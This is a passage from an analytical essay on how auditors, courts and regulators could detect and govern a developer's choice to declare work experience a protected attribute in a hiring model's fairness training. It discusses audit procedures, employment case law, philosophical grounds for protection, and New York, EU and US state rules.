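Defrance and colleagues proposed BiMi Sheets in 2025 as a standard way for developers to describe a bias-mitigation method. Each sheet's six sections cover the method itself, its place in the training process, its definition of fairness, its implementation, the datasets used to test it, and basic details such as authors and version. They published 24 sheets to start a searchable collection.

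One entry on the sheet records whether the sensitive attribute can be binary, categorical, numerical, or several categorical attributes at once. From this, an auditor can tell whether a developer could have entered years of experience directly or had to group them into bands first. But the sheet describes a method, not a particular use of it, so it would be identical whether a developer declared gender or experience.

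To detect the misuse, an auditor needs a record of each training run. The record should state the declared attribute, what its values mean, why the developer chose it, who approved it, how strong the penalty was, and what other declarations the developer tried. A summary would fit well in a *model card*, a short document that accompanies a trained model. A dishonest developer can write a false reason, but the auditor can compare the record with the code and data.

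Explanations of a model's decisions can also mislead auditors, so they should not replace tests of the model itself.

### An order of checks

The checks an auditor can run depend on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. *White-box* access adds the model's internal workings, and *outside-the-box* access covers the training data, code and documentation. Seeing the declaration requires outside-the-box access, so an auditor who has all the model's weights may still not know what the developer declared.

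An auditor with all three kinds of access should begin with the cheap checks that can expose the misuse directly:

1. Read the declaration, compare the column's values with the original records, and ask for the reason.
2. Write down which demographic attributes to test and which features the job requires, before seeing any results.
3. Measure how well the declared attribute predicts the outcome, overall and within each demographic group.
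4. Train the model several times with the penalty on and off. Compare accuracy, true positive rate gaps and flip tests.
5. Compare the decisions for people who differ in gender, race or age but have the same job-relevant features.
6. If a gap has grown but the flip test finds nothing, look for proxies with a probe, then remove the information to test whether the model uses it.

An auditor who sees only outputs can still learn a good deal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because it provides concrete evidence about how the actual system behaves. A reasonable order is:

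1. Submit pairs of applications that differ only in gender, race or age. Use realistic job descriptions and selection rules, since Karvonen and Marks found that language models that looked fair in simple tests became biased when they added such details.
2. Submit pairs that differ only in experience, changing dates and job titles to match.
3. If records of real applicants are available, compare selection rates overall and among people with the same job-relevant features.
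4. Ask for the declaration and the training records.

The first two steps are most useful together. If experience matters for the job but decisions respond to gender instead, as they did under the all-men rule, the auditor has strong reason to suspect misuse, even if the developer never reveals which attribute it declared protected.

Auditors often compare overall selection rates using the *four-fifths threshold*, which flags a system if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) includes it in a protocol for checking recruitment models before use, along with tests of the wording of job advertisements and of how models respond to stated demographics. The threshold works only as a first screen. With accurate labels, the legitimate experience rule fails it by selecting women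 at 43% of the rate for men, although the rule treats men and women with the same experience identically.

Outputs alone can't show that the declaration caused the problem. A model may ignore experience because the developer declared it protected, because the training data never included it, or because past recruiters didn't care about it. To find out which, the auditor needs the training records and, ideally, a version of the model trained without the penalty.

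## Which attributes should be protected, and who should decide

An auditor who finds that a developer declared experience protected still has to judge whether that was a mistake. Experience usually helps people do a job. But rewarding it can disadvantage women, who are more likely than men to take career breaks, and young people, who have had less time to gain it. Decades of court rulings on this conflict suggest that it is sometimes right to restrict a relevant feature, but rarely right to remove it altogether.

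### When experience may count

The main European ruling, the European Court of Justice's *B. F. Cadman v Health & Safety Executive* (2006), concerned an inspector at Britain's workplace-safety agency. She earned £35,129 a year, while four men in the same grade earned between £39,125 and £44,183. The men had served longer, partly in more junior posts, and the agency's pay system rewarded length of service. Women in her part of the agency had shorter service on average. Eurofound's *European Court upholds pay system based on length of service* (2007) attributes women's generally shorter service to maternity and childcare.

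The court ruled that an employer can normally reward length of service without proving that it matters for the particular job, because service "goes hand in hand with experience", and experience generally helps people work better. But if a worker produces evidence that raises serious doubts about whether this is true of their job, the employer has to prove that it is.

A later case against the same agency concerned how much service should count. According to Old Square Chambers' *Wilson v. HSE (EAT)* (2008), the employee accepted that pay could rise with service but objected that it kept rising for ten years. An employment tribunal thought ten years excessive but believed European law didn't allow it to intervene. The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed, holding that once an employee has raised serious doubts, a tribunal may examine the size of the reward for service as well as its existence.

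A developer could treat experience in the same way. Suppose experience improves an engineer's work for the first five years and makes no difference after that, but a hiring model adds one point for every year. A man with 14 years of experience then gets six more points than a woman with 8 who took a six-year break. If the developer caps the count at five years, both get five points and still rank above a beginner with one year. Declaring years of experience protected is much cruder, because the penalty also discourages the model from using the first five years, which do matter.

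Rewarding length of service can also disadvantage younger workers. agediscrimination.info's *Cadman v Health and Safety Executive* (2006) calls it a prime example of potential indirect age discrimination, and expresses doubt that someone with 20 years of service necessarily has more valuable experience than someone with 10 or 15.

Some employers penalise experience instead. In the Seventh Circuit case *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp* (2019), Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, applied for a job that required at least three years of relevant experience and "no more than 7 years". He had more than seven, and the company hired a 29-year-old. According to Law and the Workplace's *Seventh Circuit Limits ADEA Protections for Job Applicants* (2019), the company was concerned that a more experienced lawyer would find the work too simple and leave.

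The appeals court did not rule on whether that was a good reason. It held by eight votes to four that outside applicants cannot use the federal age-discrimination statute to challenge a neutral rule because it harms older people (a *disparate impact* claim), according to ABA Journal's *Job-seeking lawyer loses age discrimination case before full 7th Circuit*. Employees can bring such claims, and applicants can still sue over deliberate age discrimination. Congress added "applicants for employment" to the parallel rule on race and sex in 1972, but never to the one on age.

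The rule on race and sex goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required workers to have a high school diploma and pass a general aptitude test for jobs that only white employees had held. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and nobody had shown that either predicted success in the job. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the law prohibits such requirements unless the employer can show they are related to job performance. The Court wrote that a test must be "a reasonable measure of job performance" (quoted in Constitutional Law Reporter, 2017).

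The *Griggs* test distinguishes two cases in which a developer might declare experience protected, though the code would look the same in both. If a company demands ten years of experience for a job that people learn in one, the requirement may exclude more women for no good reason, and a developer may be right to remove it. If experience does make people better engineers, the law allows the employer to use it despite the disparity. A developer who declares it protected in that case removes a lawful criterion, and the model may replace it with gender, which the law almost always forbids employers to use.

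### Grounds for protecting an attribute

Judges in these cases didn't have to ask why sex, race or age deserves protection, because legislatures had already listed them. Developers have no such list in the software when they choose which attribute to declare protected, and research papers offer little help. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, observes that papers typically use a variable A for the protected attribute and give race or gender as examples, as if the choice made no difference.

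Wang gives the example of a benchmark that tests language models by applying every stereotype to every group. It counts "Women should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, and also counts the same sentence about Asians, although that may contradict the real stereotype about Asians. Wang accepts that many methods work for several attributes, but argues that anyone who applies a method designed for one attribute to another should explicitly justify doing so. A developer who applies a method designed for gender to work experience should have to give at least as good a reason, since experience isn't an identity at all.

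One reason to protect an attribute is a history of group disadvantage. The legal scholar Owen Fiss argued in *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976) that the law should above all prevent practices that worsen the position of an already subordinated group. This explains why a bias against women is more serious than a bias against people who dislike jazz. But it does not cover people who suffer because of a trait without such a history. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) describes employees whose appraisals depend on their height or weight, although neither affects their work. Inexperienced people are not a historically subordinated group either. Some women are inexperienced because employers refused to hire mothers, but declaring gender protected addresses that more directly than declaring experience protected.

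Another common reason for protecting an attribute is that people don't choose it. In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), four justices of the US Supreme Court compared sex with race because both are accidents of birth, for which people aren't responsible. But the law also protects religion, which people can change, and doesn't protect intelligence, which they can't choose. The justices distinguished sex from intelligence by adding that sex often has nothing to do with ability. Experience is only partly a matter of choice. Nobody aged 22 can have 15 years of it, and someone who stopped work to care for a sick parent may have had little choice, but other people have less experience because of the jobs they chose. An inexperienced surgeon is more likely to make mistakes, even if the inexperience wasn't a choice.

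Another approach is to protect whatever is irrelevant to the task. Fazelpour and Lipton quote a principle from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues that people who are similar with respect to a task should get similar decisions. This would protect the employees judged by height or weight. Applied to every attribute, though, it would cover hobbies, favourite colours and most other facts about an applicant, and a developer would need data on all of them. It could also leave gender unprotected when experience is missing, as in the first invented population. Gender is a useful predictor there, but that doesn't make it fair to use. The approach gives very little reason to protect experience, except where an employer demands more of it than the job needs.

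The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen relies on *social salience* in *Born Free and Equal?* (2013). A group is socially salient if perceived membership in it affects how people treat one another in many areas of life. Gender meets this condition, unlike eye colour. A critic can reply that an employer who rejects everyone with green eyes still treats them unfairly. Fazelpour and Lipton add that algorithms may create new "protected groups" by treating some people badly on grounds that no list of protected attributes includes. Years of experience affect hiring and pay but little else, so social salience is a poor reason to protect them.

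On all four grounds, the main reasons to protect experience are that it is linked with gender or age, or that an employer has asked for too much of it. A developer can usually address the link by declaring gender or age protected, and an excessive requirement by lowering it.

Choosing which attributes to protect also doesn't settle every question of fairness. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant regardless of the case. The judge treats all groups equally, but defendants who deserved parole still have a complaint. A hiring model that loses access to experience and then selects at random also treats men and women equally, but qualified applicants of both sexes could reasonably expect an employer to consider their experience. Whoever decides which attributes to protect therefore also has to consider which attributes applicants are entitled to have taken into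 account.

### Who could decide

Fazelpour and Lipton draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who asks what causes an injustice and who should be responsible for correcting it. In hiring, job experts and model experts are rarely the same people, and neither group has much authority to decide which attributes society should protect.

Legislatures have the best claim to decide which attributes are protected, because they debate in public and voters can replace their members. They can also act quickly, though they don't always. Congress extended the race and sex rule to applicants a year after *Griggs*, but 47 years after that, when *Kleber* was decided, it still hadn't done the same for age. Courts can adapt general wording to new practices, as the Supreme Court did in *Griggs*, but they have to wait for someone to sue. An applicant rejected by a model rarely knows which attributes the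 developer declared protected, and so may never discover grounds to sue.

A regulator can write more detailed rules and inspect companies before anyone complains. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of some automated hiring tools, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection specified the calculations for it. But DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of problems with complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

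The law's wording also makes enforcement harder. It applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. In NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), the researcher Jacob Metcalf says this gives employers "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether the law covers them.

Developers know most about the model. They can compare versions trained with and without a declaration, and may notice a misleading feature that no legislator would think of, such as the background colour of an image. But they often know little about the job, and they benefit from a good fairness score.

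An employer is the best source of information on which features are task-relevant, because it knows whether its engineers need one year of experience or five and is legally responsible for its hiring. It is a less reliable judge of which features to restrict. CareFusion understood the lawyer position it was advertising, but its cap on experience excluded many older lawyers. The court dismissed Kleber's disparate impact claim without requiring the company to justify the cap.

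People judged by a model can report harms that others miss. A woman returning from a career break, for instance, may know that employers count her unpaid work for a professional body as a gap. Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), warn that when companies collect demographic data to make systems fairer, the groups concerned can lose the power to define what counts as unfair treatment. They consider one remedy to be participatory data governance, which gives those groups a say in how organisations collect and use the data. This is harder to arrange in hiring, where applicants are scattered and a company may never hear from those it rejects. Affected people also disagree with one another.

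### What people consider fair to use

Researchers have measured some of this disagreement. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people about a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They asked whether it was fair for the tool to use various kinds of information, and how people rated each kind on eight properties:

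- whether the information is reliable
- whether it is relevant
- whether it is private
- whether people can choose it
- whether it causes the outcome
- whether using it could create a vicious cycle
- whether using it could make outcomes less equal between groups
- whether it results from belonging to a sensitive group

The researchers used each person's ratings of these properties to predict whether that person would call the feature fair, and the predictions were right more than 85% of the time. People often disagreed about fairness, but much of the disagreement came from differences in their ratings, which evidence can sometimes change. If two people disagree about using experience because one thinks it is irrelevant to the job, data on job performance might resolve the disagreement.

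The properties can also conflict. Experience would probably score well on relevance and reliability. But when a woman has less experience because she cared for children, the gap results partly from her gender, and using experience to make decisions could make outcomes less equal. The survey describes how people weigh such considerations, not how they should.

For another of the group's papers, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), people said whether a feature was fair to use in itself, whether it was fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it was fair even if it increased disparity between groups. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, list the three resulting measures among those for procedural fairness, which concerns how a system makes decisions rather than the outcomes.

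Conditional questions like these suit experience much better than a simple choice between protected and unprotected. Someone might approve of a hiring model using experience because it improves accuracy, then change their mind on learning that it also means hiring fewer women. A survey about the misuse would also need a question about whether it is fair to remove experience if the model then relies more on gender. Without that question, people might support protecting experience because they assume nothing will take its place.

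Whom to ask matters too. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues, 2022) found that people's political views and personal experience of bail decisions affected which features they considered fair to use in those decisions. A panel balanced by age, race and gender could therefore still give a one-sided answer. *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness* (Emma Pierson, 2017) found that women were less likely than men to want gender used in an algorithm that recommends courses to students.

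These surveys are useful evidence about public opinion, but most concern criminal justice, where people may object to features they would accept in hiring. A majority vote would also be a poor way to choose protected attributes, since an unpopular minority may need protection most.

### What the law would catch

A developer who declares work experience a protected attribute leaves a record of that choice in the training settings and may change how the model treats demographic groups. Most existing laws concern only how those groups fare.

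New York City's audits are the most specific. The Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* require an auditor to calculate a tool's selection rates by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an *impact ratio*. The rules do not require rates by age or disability. *Null Compliance* (2024) avoids the term "bias audit" because the audit measures only one kind of bias, and only for race and gender. The city still relies on the law, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in the country.

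If a model completely replaced experience with gender and selected only men, the audit would reveal it, because women's impact ratio would be zero. A partial replacement might look like an ordinary difference in qualifications. The audit could entirely miss a model that replaced experience with age, which is probably a better substitute for experience than gender is.

According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require employers to act on a bad audit result, although other discrimination laws still apply. The tool's developer isn't responsible for the audit. If an employer never recorded applicants' gender or race, the auditor is not allowed to infer them but can use other employers' records or test data. DCWP has set no requirements for test data, so a developer who collected only years of experience could still pass an audit based on very different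 applicants.

Another gap is that auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In one of the city's own worked examples, a tool assesses 2,571 people whose sex and race are known. The only group with an impact ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, is Native American women, at 0.789. There are only 17 of them, so the summary could omit their ratio. The auditor would still have to report the group's size and selection rate and explain the omission. The case for leaving the ratio out is that selecting one more woman from the group would have raised it to 0.90.

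The most useful part of the New York law for detecting this misuse may be the requirement that employers tell applicants which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. If a developer had successfully removed experience from the tool's assessment, an accurate notice for an engineering job would leave it out, and an applicant or reporter might ask why. But an employer can post a general notice on its website that does not refer to any particular job.

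The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes closer to regulating the declaration itself. It classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take suitable measures to prevent them. Annex IV requires technical documentation of the main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the system is meant to optimise. Complete documentation would therefore disclose and explain a penalty on experience. Authorities can ask for the documentation, but applicants have no general right to see it.

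Article 10 also lets providers process especially sensitive personal data, such as race, religion and health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. They must meet several conditions, including limits on access and reuse. A developer needs no such exception to process years of experience. This makes sense for privacy, but wrongly declaring experience protected can therefore involve less legal work than declaring race protected. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to more systems and postponing the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those used in hiring. Neither the 2024 text nor the proposal lists the attributes that developers may or may not declare protected.

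EU equality law also covers the results. The directives that the court considered in *Cadman* treat a neutral practice as indirect discrimination if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without a good reason. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. This helps an applicant who can't see the training settings, but she still needs enough evidence to establish those facts.

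In the United States, Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. The order couldn't repeal the *Griggs* test, which Congress had written into the employment statute in 1991, so applicants can still sue employers themselves. But a rejected woman can't easily find out on her own that a model has selected hardly any women, whereas an agency can demand the records. The order doesn't affect claims of deliberate discrimination, which could include an employer knowingly using a model that takes gender as an input and scores men higher.

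Some states go further. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in recruitment and hiring if it has the effect of discriminating against protected classes, which include people aged 40 and over. It also bans the use of zip codes as a proxy for those classes. An older applicant such as Kleber might therefore have a state claim over an employer's use of AI where the federal statute offers none. The wording leaves some doubt, because the ban refers to discrimination against "employees", the word on which Kleber lost, but it also explicitly covers recruitment and hiring, so a reading that excludes applicants is less likely. Illinois has no rule about removing a qualification so that a proxy becomes useful.

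Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024 before postponing it, took a broader approach. It required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and to tell customers how they had tested for it and tried to reduce it. The protected characteristics included age. A developer who had declared experience protected might have had to tell customers about the fairness training. But "we removed protected information from the model" would sound like compliance to a customer who didn't ask what information was removed.

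### A minimum list, with reasons for additions

Legislators could combine these approaches by setting a minimum list of demographic attributes, including age, that every audit of a hiring model must cover. A developer who wanted to declare any other attribute protected in training would have to give a written reason, which someone outside the company could review.

A required list of protected attributes would be the main safeguard against this misuse. A developer who declared experience protected would still have to report how the model treats men and women and older and younger applicants. The list would also prevent the developer from choosing the attribute that gives the best result, a form of fairness hacking. It should state what to measure, not what to penalise, because a penalty on gender can also remove a legitimate job requirement.

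The written reason would let a reviewer question the declaration before the model rejects anyone. *Cadman* suggests a suitable standard. The reviewer could presume that experience helps people do their jobs, and accept its removal only if the developer had evidence that raised serious doubts about this for the job in question. A correlation between experience and gender would not be enough. The developer would also have to explain why a smaller change, such as counting no more than five years, would not solve the problem. Developers could still justify useful additions. For example, they could explain in a few lines why a digit classifier should not use background colour.

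One objection is that any fixed list of protected attributes leaves people out. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that fairness metrics compare only the listed groups, so employees judged by height or weight go unnoticed. Allowing additions helps only if someone wants to make them, and a company under pressure to save money may protect only the attributes the law requires. A legislature could also let applicants and employee groups propose additions, which would give affected people some power without relying on them to find every problem.

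The tests would also require sensitive data. Andrus and Villeneuve describe the risks that people will lose privacy or be assigned to the wrong category, and that companies will use the data for other purposes. These risks are a good reason to have an independent auditor hold the data instead of the employer, and to accept voluntary answers even if some are missing, but they are a weaker reason not to test at all, since a company without the data can't tell whether its model has begun to reject women.

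Written reasons may turn into standard paragraphs that nobody reads. New York's regulator has struggled to check whether audits exist, so it is unlikely to examine the arguments in them. A short rule would be easier to enforce. It could require a full explanation only when the declared attribute strongly predicts the outcome within each demographic group, as work experience does in the population with accurate labels. Most harmless additions would then need little paperwork, and reviewers could focus on the few that might remove a real qualification.

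A developer can also avoid the duty to explain declarations by deleting the experience column before training and never calling it fairness training. The effect on the model may be worse, because deletion is a use penalty. Requiring developers to explain every feature they leave out would be unworkable. The required tests would still apply, because they measure how the finished model treats people, whatever the developer called the change. So if legislators could adopt only half of the proposal, the list of attributes to test would protect applicants better than the duty to explain declarations.
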